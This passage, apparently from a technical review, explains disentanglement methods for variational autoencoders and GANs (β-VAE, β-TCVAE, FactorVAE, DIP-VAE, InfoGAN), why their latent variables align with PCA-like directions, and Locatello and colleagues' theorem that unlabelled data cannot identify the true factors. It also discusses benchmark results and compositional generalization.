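It isn't obvious why a higher cost should separate factors. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), showed that the KL cost, averaged over the dataset, is the sum of three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

In this formula q(z) is the distribution of the latent variables over the whole dataset, and q(z_j) is that of latent variable j alone.

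- **Information about the input**, I(x; z), is how much the latent variables reveal about which picture the encoder received.
- **Total correlation** is how far the latent variables are from being statistically independent of one another.
- **Mismatch with the prior** is how far each latent variable, taken alone, is from a standard normal distribution.

β-VAE multiplies all three by β, including the information that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues' own method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation.

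To illustrate the difference, suppose two latent variables are jointly normal over the dataset, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder's noise always has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives values in nats, with β = 4, for a correlation of 0.6 between the variables and for no correlation.

| Correlation | Information | Total correlation | Mismatch | β-VAE cost | β-TCVAE cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
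| 0.6 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0 | 5.55 | 2.06 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 5.55 | 1.39 |

The β-VAE penalty is the same in both rows. Independent latent variables have an advantage in β-VAE only because they carry more information for the same penalty, which can improve reconstruction. In β-TCVAE, they also receive a smaller penalty.

### Other ways to encourage independence

*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduces FactorVAE, whose objective is equivalent to that of β-TCVAE. It adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss, so γ = 3 corresponds to β = 4 in β-TCVAE. The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to calculate because it depends on every picture in the dataset. β-TCVAE estimates it with a weighted formula on each small batch of pictures, which is biased but requires no extra network.

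FactorVAE trains a third network, the discriminator. The program shuffles each latent variable separately across a batch of codes, so a shuffled code can combine one picture's value for the first latent variable with another picture's value for the second. Shuffling removes any dependence between latent variables but leaves each one's distribution intact. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and the better it can do so, the higher the estimated total correlation. In Kim and Mnih's tests, the estimate was consistently lower than the true total correlation, but training still reduced the true value.

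Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement. If every latent variable is independent noise, total correlation is zero, but the code contains no information about the input.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduces DIP-VAE. This method uses covariance, which is easier to calculate. It adds one penalty when two latent variables are correlated over the dataset and another when any variable's variance differs from 1. Version I applies the penalties to the encoder's means, and version II applies them to the latent variables with their noise included. Kumar and colleagues recommend version II when there are more latent variables than factors, because version I keeps every latent variable active and may split one factor among several of them.

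Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence, which matters for circular dimensions such as hue. If hues are spread evenly around a circle, the circle's two coordinates have zero covariance, so DIP-VAE's extra penalty allows them once they are scaled to a variance of 1. But they are far from independent, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, which penalize total correlation, therefore discourage a hue circle, even though the linear symmetry-based definition requires one.

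### Letting information in gradually

Burgess and colleagues proposed a different method, which researchers later named AnnealedVAE. It replaces the β term with γ · |KL − C|, where C is a target for the KL term in nats. C starts near zero and rises slowly during training. For dSprites, it rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps, with γ = 1,000. The slow increase is meant to let the network encode the most useful factor first and then add others without disturbing it, with enough capacity by the end to produce sharp images.

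"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" tested which factors are most useful for rebuilding pictures by giving a simplified model the true dSprites factors, adding adjustable noise to each, and gradually raising C, the target amount of information the model encodes. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position. It began to encode size at about 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation. The rebuilt pictures had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4, and the right rotation at 23.8.

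This order reflects pixel error, since drawing a white shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong. The order need not match what matters to people. For example, a change in gaze direction alters very few pixels in a photograph of a face, but people notice it at once.

On a coloured version of dSprites, the full method separated position, size, shape and rotation, and used three latent variables for colour. The human colour domain also has three dimensions, but the paper does not identify the three axes the method found, which could be amounts of red, green and blue light rather than the dimensions of human colour.

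### InfoGAN

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. As each network improves, it forces the other to improve. Nothing in this training gives the individual random numbers a meaning.

InfoGAN divides the generator's input into ordinary noise and a short code. Another network learns to recover the code from the finished picture, and the objective rewards the generator when that network succeeds. The reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and picture, so the generator has to use the code. β-VAE, by contrast, penalises this mutual information.

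With InfoGAN, the user has to choose the form of the code in advance. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the code had one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables. After training without labels, the ten values largely matched the ten digits, with an error rate of 5% when the experimenters assigned each value to a digit. The continuous variables controlled slant and width. However, the experimenters had already supplied the number of categories by choosing a variable with ten values. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) later proposed InfoGAN for obtaining the dimensions of conceptual spaces.

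### What the original papers found

Higgins and colleagues scored their models on dSprites with a test that predates MIG. The tester generates pairs of pictures that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the others. A simple classifier then tries to identify the shared factor from the differences between the two pictures' latent variables, averaged across the pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
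|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN (trained with some supervision) | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

The third-best trained method in the table is principal component analysis (PCA), a linear technique from 1901. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

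β-VAE's near-perfect score is weaker evidence of disentanglement than it seems. Kim and Mnih left shape out of the same test and found a β-VAE that scored 100% even though it had captured only position and size, not rotation, because the classifier could identify rotation by elimination. In their own stricter test on dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73, with equally accurate reconstructions. Neither reliably captured shape. On Shapes3D, the best runs of both methods scored a perfect 1.00, but across many runs both had difficulty separating shape from size. A stabilised version of InfoGAN did poorly on dSprites, where it learned only size and tried to encode position in a variable meant for shape.

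β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG in Chen and colleagues' comparison on dSprites and computer-generated faces, though about half its runs could still turn out badly. It also did better than β-VAE when the experimenters made the direction of a face depend on its elevation, but such dependence lowered every method's chances of success. (A later comparison of 12,000 models, in the next section, found that luck and settings often mattered more than the choice of method.)

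On dSprites, the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues used two latent variables for rotation, apparently as the cosine and sine of an angle. This is a partial exception to the finding that ordinary training does not produce circular representations. The two variables went through a full cycle once per turn for the heart, twice for the oval and four times for the square. They therefore followed how the shape looked rather than the angle used to draw it, which made them closer to a phenomenal dimension than to the generative factor.

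For chairs and photographs there was no full list of true factors, so researchers varied one latent variable at a time and described what changed in the decoded picture. On chairs, β-VAE separated viewing angle, width and leg style, and could produce an armchair on a round office base, a combination that did not occur in the data. β-TCVAE also separated material and the rotation of swivel legs. On faces, both β-VAE and InfoGAN separated lighting, elevation and viewing angle.

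On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, Chen and colleagues counted 15 attributes, including skin colour, face width and baldness. Some of the latent variables are odd by human standards. One in β-TCVAE added a moustache in one direction and glasses in the other, although the two are not opposites, and one in β-VAE ran from elderly men to younger women. Each is a single number that changes a face smoothly, but neither matches a single way in which people judge faces to be alike.

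### Descendants in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still in use, as baselines and as parts of newer systems. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) discusses β-VAE as a way to find the factors behind astronomical images, and notes the loss of detail at high β. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits the total correlation in β-TCVAE into further parts, so that the penalty applies to groups of latent variables as well as single ones. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 method that replaces total correlation with a more general penalty on partial correlation.

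For domains such as colour, it would be better to penalise dependence only between groups of latent variables, and allow it within each group, than to penalise dependence between all the variables.

Other researchers have changed the underlying model. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines FactorVAE's penalty with latent variables that take only a fixed set of values. Its model controlled single factors more steadily than FactorVAE on one set of computer-generated scenes, but both the new model and β-VAE had trouble with MPI3D, a set of robot-arm pictures. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses flow matching, a technique for generating data by gradually transforming noise. Success on pictures may not carry over to other data. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) argues that ways of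 interpreting image VAEs fail on tables of data.

### Why the latent variables line up with factors

Chen and colleagues attributed β-VAE's success to the total correlation term, which favors independent latent variables. But independence doesn't explain why the variables line up with size and position rather than with mixtures of them. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the standard normal prior. If the decoder undoes the rotation, the ideal VAE objective also keeps the same value, even though every latent variable may now be a mixture of factors.

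Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a shortcut in the encoder's design. The noise in different latent variables could be correlated, but in practice the encoder outputs only a separate standard deviation for each variable (a diagonal covariance matrix), because this is easier to compute. Rotating the latent variables would generally require correlated noise, which this encoder can't represent, so rotation affects how well the model can satisfy the objective. Burgess and colleagues had suspected this, and Rolínek and colleagues proved it for a simplified form of the objective.

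Their example has a decoder with two latent variables, x and y, and three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x does much more damage than noise in y. The expected squared error from the noise is

50σ_x² + 3σ_y²

The KL penalty limits how small the noise can be overall. If we fix the product σ_x σ_y at 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5, with little noise in x and a lot in y. If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, each new latent variable is an equal mixture of x and y. The weights become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest error rises to 2√(30.5 · 22.5) ≈ 52.4, because both mixtures now affect the picture and a lot of noise in either would cause a large error. Training therefore favours keeping influential and uninfluential directions in separate latent variables, as PCA does.

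According to their theorem, the best solutions for a nonlinear decoder are locally orthogonal. If we treat a picture as a point with one coordinate per pixel, small changes in different latent variables move that point in perpendicular directions.

The experiments support this explanation. When Rolínek and colleagues allowed correlated noise in β-VAE, its score on a variant of MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on dSprites, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. The three-way split of the KL cost also holds for correlated noise, so this model still had a penalty on total correlation, but the penalty was not enough to produce disentanglement. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from normalizing flows, a family of models with reversible encoders, which have the same penalty but generally do not disentangle. Penalizing total correlation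 may still help once the noise has broken the symmetry, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation tended to have higher MIG.

By 2026, theoretical work usually started from the diagonal noise, as in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024). If two factors have equal and perpendicular effects on the picture, a linear decoder does equally well with any rotation of them. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are nearly such a pair, yet β-VAE usually separates them, so the linear example cannot fully explain how it finds separate factors.

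### Removing the effect with small changes to the pictures

If this explanation is right, VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because the factors happen to match the directions the noise favours. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* by changing the pictures without changing the factors.

They trained several β-VAEs on the same dataset and picked one whose latent variables matched the factors well and one whose latent variables mixed them. They then trained another network to make a small change to each picture, calculated from its true factors. The changes made the mixed code better for reconstruction and the well-separated code worse. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D, where pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Finally, they trained new models on the altered pictures and, as a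 control, others on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size.

The table gives the average MIG over ten runs on Shapes3D. The last two methods learn from sequences of pictures, and permutation contrastive learning (PCL) is the only one that is not a VAE.

| Method | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
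| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every VAE did much worse on the altered pictures, while random noise did little harm. PCL was unaffected, so the altered pictures still contained enough information to recover the factors as well as before. Adjusting each VAE's main setting helped little, except at strengths where the model began to drop factors.

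The results on dSprites are less clear. β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the targeted changes, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE's score fell further with random noise (0.27 to 0.16) than with the targeted changes (0.27 to 0.20). Images in dSprites differ from one another in relatively few pixels, so noise can hide the weaker factors.

The Shapes3D result undermines the claim that these methods discover the generative factors. Both versions of the dataset have the same factors, in the same combinations, and nearly the same pictures, but β-VAE separates the factors in one and mixes them in the other. The method is better described as finding the directions that give the lowest loss when it reconstructs images from a noisy code. These directions match the generative factors in some datasets, and Higgins and colleagues themselves described alignment with factors that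 people find intuitive as common but "not guaranteed".

A defender of β-VAE could reply that the altered pictures are artificial, since Zietlow and colleagues needed the true factors to make them and deliberately searched for changes that would mislead a VAE. Natural pictures might suit β-VAE much better, in which case its preference for the directions of greatest local variation would be a useful inductive bias. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether natural data have the required structure. This is hard to check because the test requires the true factors, and nobody has a complete list of them for photographs.

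## Why can unlabelled data alone not settle which factors are the right ones?

Zietlow and colleagues had to alter their pictures to mislead a VAE, but even unaltered data cannot identify the right factors on its own. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that, for any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix those factors together and still produce exactly the same data. No method that learns only from unlabelled data can tell which set is right unless it also makes assumptions.

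### Rotating two normal factors

Suppose a program draws pictures of fruit and varies two factors, hue (z₁, from red to yellow) and size (z₂). It chooses each independently from a standard normal distribution. The probability density of a pair of values is then

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

By Pythagoras, z₁² + z₂² is the squared distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the centre. The density depends on nothing else, so a plot of many fruits forms a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Turning the cloud by 45 degrees gives each fruit two new coordinates:

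u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second program could choose them at random, compute the hue as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and the size as (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and then draw the fruit. It would produce every picture exactly as often as the first program, but with different factors. Increasing u₂ alone makes a fruit yellower and larger, and increasing u₁ alone makes it yellower and smaller.

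A network with one latent variable for hue and another for size is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the pictures, and completely entangled if the second did. A penalty on total correlation cannot distinguish the two cases, because total correlation is zero for both pairs of factors. More pictures don't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with learning from labels, where even a simple method like copying the labels of the nearest examples becomes reliable with unlimited data.

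### The proof for other distributions

The example relies on the round shape of the cloud, and with some other distributions the rotation can be detected. If hue and size are uniform between 0 and 1, for instance, the points fill a square. After a 45-degree turn the square stands on one corner, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because whenever one is at its extreme the other must be at its middle value. A learner could therefore reject the rotated factors.

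Locatello and colleagues get around this with a detour through the normal distribution:

1. Replace each factor's value with the share of values that lie below it. The result is uniform between 0 and 1. (Factors that are already uniform on this range don't change.)
2. Replace that share with the value that has the same share below it in a standard normal distribution. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1.
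3. Rotate the resulting point.
4. Undo step 2, and then step 1.

For two uniform factors and a 45-degree turn, four points move as follows:

| Original factors | After step 2 | After the rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.84, 0.5) | (0.99, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.5, 0.84) | (0, 0.99) | (−0.70, 0.70) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (0, 1.41) | (0.5, 0.92) |

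The middle point, where both factors are 0.5, does not move. Raising only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.84 raises both new factors to about 0.76. Yet the new factors are as independent as the old ones and fill the square just as evenly.

The theorem holds for any number d > 1 of independent factors whose distribution has a density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the space of factors onto itself such that

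- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- every derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere, so a change in any one of the old factors changes all the new ones.

With more than two factors, step 3 uses an orthogonal (distance-preserving) matrix A with no zero entries. The other steps treat each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule ∂f_i/∂z_j equals A_ij multiplied by nonzero numbers. The proof constructs infinitely many suitable matrices by taking A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is any vector of length 1 with no entry equal to 0 or ±1/√2. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect something similar for dependent ones.

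### An older result about mixed signals

Statisticians already knew most of this from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. If each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, ICA can recover them as long as at most one source is normally distributed. Two normal sources again form a round cloud, so the data don't show which axes were the original ones.

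Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee disappears when the mixture can be nonlinear. A construction dating back to Georges Darmois in the 1950s produces independent variables from almost any data. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but they can be replaced with two new variables: a person's height percentile, and their weight percentile among people of the same height. These are independent, because at every height the weight percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100. Together they also determine the person's height and weight. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent variables that fits the data equally well. Because this method works on almost any data, finding independent variables is very weak evidence that they produced the data.

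Locatello and colleagues themselves call their theorem perhaps unsurprising in light of this work. They added an explicit construction of rival factors that have the same distribution as the originals, with each rival factor depending on all the originals. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, credits Olivier Bachem with the first sketch of the theorem.

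### Looking for domains instead of single dimensions

Some of this ambiguity might not matter for quality domains. If a network keeps colour in one subspace and position in another, it doesn't matter much which axes it uses inside each. But although Locatello and colleagues stated the theorem for single dimensions, the construction also mixes whole groups of dimensions.

Suppose there are five factors, three for colour and two for position. Since the matrix A has no zero entries, each of the five new coordinates depends on all five old ones. Whichever three new coordinates we call "colour" will also change when the object moves, and the other two will also change when its hue does.

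Grouping factors into domains reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. With three dimensions for colour and two for position, specifying a rotation takes ten angles. Three of these can describe a rotation within colour and one a rotation within position, and these four do not matter if the aim is only to separate the domains. The other six mix colour with position, and unlabelled data still cannot determine them.

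Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* describes a ball on a field, whose position we could give in Cartesian coordinates or in polar ones (distance and direction from the centre). If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent and the polar ones are not. On a circular field, the reverse is true. Independence therefore favours different dimensions depending on the field's shape, but both pairs describe the same domain, position.

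### What the theorem leaves open

Despite the theorem, a method can still succeed on a particular dataset. A β-VAE came close to the right factors in Kim and Mnih's best runs on Shapes3D. But success isn't guaranteed, because the same β-VAE would give the same answer if the mixed factors were the true ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires an inductive bias that makes the method prefer certain solutions, and data whose structure matches that bias, so that the preferred solution is correct.

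Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, accept the theorem but argue that fairly general assumptions make disentanglement possible without labels. As in linear ICA, they assume that the factors are not normally distributed. They also assume local isometry, which means that a small change of a given size in the factors changes the picture by the same amount, whichever factor changes and wherever it starts. In symbols, JᵀJ = I, where J is the matrix of rates at which the pixels change with the factors.

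Each assumption rules out what the other allows. Rotating two normal factors preserves all distances, so isometry alone cannot exclude it. The detour for uniform factors does not preserve distances. Moving the first factor from 0.5 to 0.84, a distance of 0.34, moves the new point by about 0.37, while moving it from 0.84 to 0.98, a distance of 0.14, moves the new point by about 0.24. If equal steps in the old factors changed the picture equally, equal steps in the new ones don't, and a learner can reject the new factors.

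Their method combines two older algorithms. The first, Hessian eigenmaps, finds the nearest neighbours of each picture, treats each neighbourhood as flat, and joins the neighbourhoods into one map. If local isometry holds, this recovers the factors up to a linear mixture, which the second algorithm, ICA, then undoes. The proof also allows the true factors to be on distorted scales, as long as some rescaling of each one makes the isometry hold.

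Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images made with StyleGAN2, an image-generating network. Each set had two known factors, such as the pose and fur colour of a cat. On one set of cats, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder designed to use few dimensions. The method succeeded on all eight sets, while the standard autoencoders did no better than PCA. It also ran in seconds, while an autoencoder took over an hour.

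These results show that learning factors from unlabelled data is still worth pursuing despite the theorem, but the assumptions are more restrictive than they appear. The fruit pictures violate local isometry because a change of hue recolours more pixels on a large fruit than on a small one, and rescaling hue alone or size alone cannot correct this. The "true" factors in the realistic pictures were directions that PCA had found in StyleGAN2 and that looked meaningful to people, which is different from starting with the dimensions people use. Coverage was also very dense, with 3,000 pictures for two factors. Horan and colleagues say that methods of this kind can give misleading results with sparser samples and have difficulty handling very large datasets.

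Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* shows that a mixture that is only close to a local isometry still allows recovery up to a linear mixture and small errors. "Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" requires only that different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions and that every combination of their values can occur, with some further technical conditions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also relies on how factors act on the data rather than how they are distributed. (Labels, pairs of pictures and other kinds of extra information are a matter for the next section.)

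"Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" (Simon and colleagues, 2026) also illustrates the original problem. It reports on 720 normalizing flows trained on artificial data, half of them with a penalty that favours perpendicular effects. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery.

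### A comparison with "grue"

The theorem resembles Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that means green before a certain date and blue after it. In both cases, the available evidence fits two descriptions equally well, though one seems obviously artificial. This comparison is an interpretation and not part of the proof.

It is hard to say what makes it artificial. Although u₂ is a mixture of hue and size, hue equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so hue would be the mixture to someone who started with u₁ and u₂. Goodman made the same point about words. "Green" and "blue" are no simpler in themselves than "grue" and "bleen". If "bleen" means blue before the date and green afterwards, a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards.

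Unlike the two fruit programs, the two hypotheses about emeralds make different predictions, so people could test them by waiting for the date and looking. The fruit programs make the same predictions about every picture, including future ones. People can tell them apart only with something other than more pictures, for example by turning one program's dials and watching what happens.

Gärdenfors excludes "grue" because its region in the space of colour and time is not convex. This test can't exclude the rotated factors, because a convex region stays convex when rotated. But rotation does change which regions count as properties. "Red" is a range of hue, which becomes a slanted band across u₁ and u₂ in the new coordinates. If u₁ and u₂ were separate domains, "red" would not be a property, but a range of u₂, which combines yellowness and size, would be. Criterion P therefore works only once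 somebody has supplied the domains. Gärdenfors can take them from people's judgements of similarity, but a network trained on unlabelled pictures has no such judgements.

Quine, whose argument for innate dimensions Gärdenfors borrows, answered Goodman's puzzle in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". He argued that natural selection favours creatures whose innate spacing of qualities suits their environment. This matches the two requirements of Locatello and colleagues fairly well. A method's inductive bias corresponds to a creature's innate spacing, and natural selection explains why that spacing fits the environment. No comparable process fits a VAE's bias to its data. Its bias towards certain axes comes from its diagonal noise, which engineers chose for convenience.

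### A test with more than 12,000 models

Because real datasets have structure, the theorem cannot determine how well existing methods work in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They compared six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. All had ten latent variables and the same network architecture. They tried six regularization strengths for each method (β in the case of β-VAE), with 50 random seeds for each setting, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 combinations.

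The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with coloured shapes or difficult backgrounds, Shapes3D, and two collections of pictures of cars and toys. One background used random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*.

Locatello and colleagues judged the models by six disentanglement scores. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed, and no method was consistently the best. The settings were fixed in advance, so a method might have done better with values they didn't try, but the seed would still have affected the scores.

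Because results vary between runs, researchers need a way to recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall VAE objective or estimated total correlation could identify these runs. They found some correlations between these measures and the disentanglement scores, but no reliable pattern.

Another option is to find a good setting on a labelled dataset and transfer it to an unlabelled one. To test this, researchers ran 10,000 trials. In each, they picked a score, a dataset and a seed at random, found the setting that did best, and compared a new model with that setting against a randomly chosen model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the transferred setting did at least as well. Chance would give about 50%.

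| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The best figure is for a case of little practical use, because the researcher already has labels for the dataset. When both the dataset and the score are new, the choice is only slightly better than random. Settings transferred well only between dSprites and its coloured variant.

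The scores also disagreed to some extent. Five of the six were correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on the other datasets. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each latent variable depends on at most one factor. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed closely, and two scores based on holding one factor fixed agreed closely with each other. Locatello and colleagues extended the study in 2020 to over 14,000 models and eight datasets, and traced the disagreements to differences in how the scores define disentanglement and how they estimate the relationship between latent variables and factors.

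Most of these disentanglement methods penalise dependence between latent variables after adding noise, but researchers usually use the means, without the noise, as the representation. Stronger regularization lowered the total correlation of the noisy values but generally raised that of the means. The representation researchers use can therefore become more dependent even when training reduces the dependence it penalises. Only DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises dependence between the means, kept their total correlation low.

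### Do disentangled representations need fewer examples?

Researchers often justify disentanglement by its benefits for later tasks. If a network already stores size separately, a second program should need only a few labelled examples to learn to report it. Locatello and colleagues tested this by dividing the second program's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

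Accuracy rose with most of the disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D. But some scores may partly measure how much information the representation contains, and more information would raise accuracy whether or not the representation is disentangled.

This is weak evidence against disentanglement, as Locatello and colleagues admit, because few of their models were well disentangled. The task also only required reporting the factors. In a separate 2019 study of visual puzzles, Sjoerd van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues did find that disentangled representations helped programs learn from fewer examples.

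### New combinations of familiar factors

People who have seen only blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square. A representation that stores colour and shape separately seems well suited to this, and many researchers have expected it to help. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested the idea by leaving some combinations out of training and then asking VAEs to reconstruct them. On dSprites there were three levels of difficulty:

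- **One small combination missing.** Training left out small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles, 1 of 243 similar groups of pictures.
- **A pair of values missing.** Training left out all squares in the right half of the picture, but included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **A range of values missing.** Training left out everything in the right half.

Every model managed the first task and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled it was. The results were the same on Shapes3D. However, the models failed in different ways. When shown a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen in that position.

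Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors as its input. This perfectly disentangled model failed too. In case plain reconstruction was too easy, they then trained models to change one factor of a picture to match a second picture, such as giving a heart the size of the shape in the second picture. The table shows how disentangled these models became and their average error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

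| Missing from training | DCI disentanglement | Error in training | Error on missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small combination | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A pair of values | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

The third task is arguably unfair, since a model cannot recombine values it has never seen, but separate factors were supposed to make the second task possible. Montero and colleagues conclude that all the models relied on overall similarity to the training pictures, which is enough only when the training set still contains very similar pictures.

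In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to draw a blurred spot from its exact x and y position. The training positions formed a square ring, so the decoder saw every value of x and every value of y, but no spot in the middle. When asked for a spot in the middle, it superimposed training pictures that shared the requested x or y, and so drew several spots. The two factors were separate in the input, but later layers mixed them again. The decoder succeeded when its architecture or a special selection of training pictures forced it to translate each factor into pixels separately.

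### Recognition is easier than drawing

The failures above mostly concern decoders that produce pictures. Disentanglement has more support in networks that only recognise what a picture contains.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models with labels for every factor. They varied how many factors a test picture could share with its closest match in training. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were almost perfect when the two could share at least two factors, but struggled when they could share only one. Networks with a separate sub-network for each factor beat the best ordinary architecture by 21.38% on average, but used up to seven times as many parameters as a standard network. Separating only the first layer gave much of the benefit and added at most 16% more parameters.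 On I-RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles, a standard network scored 11% on new combinations, one with only the first layer separated scored 66%, and a fully separated one scored 76%.

So separation can help a great deal, but the network reached only 76% even with labels and a purpose-built architecture. *FlowComposer* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, on models that name unfamiliar pairs of attributes and objects in photographs. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects worsened the results on all three datasets, even though the component separated them imperfectly and sometimes discarded useful information.

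Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approach the question from the other side and ask what a representation must look like if a simple linear classifier is to recognise new combinations. They use "concept" loosely, for factors such as colour or shape. For factors with two values each, and under fairly strict conditions, they prove that the representation of a picture must be a sum of one part per factor:

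representation = part for its colour + part for its shape + …

The parts must change in perpendicular directions for different factors. One condition is that retraining the classifier on a different selection of combinations must not change its predictions. Real systems satisfy this condition only roughly.

Pretrained vision models partly fit this description. Sums of this kind accounted for 40–60% of the variation in their representations, compared with 12–42% in a random baseline. Directions for different factors had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that fitted the description better were also more accurate on new combinations, though this correlation doesn't show that the structure caused the accuracy.

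This requirement is weaker than the one most disentanglement scores impose, and it suits domains better. The subspaces must be perpendicular to each other, but the arrangement within each can take any form. In the pretrained models, factors with ordered or continuous values usually needed no more than four dimensions, and often no more than two.

The results for drawing and recognition are compatible. If a representation holds colour and shape separately, a linear classifier can identify either one in a combination it has not seen, but a decoder still has to learn how the two jointly determine thousands of pixels. The harder cases are those in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on these cases and still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear.

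## What extra information makes the factors recoverable?

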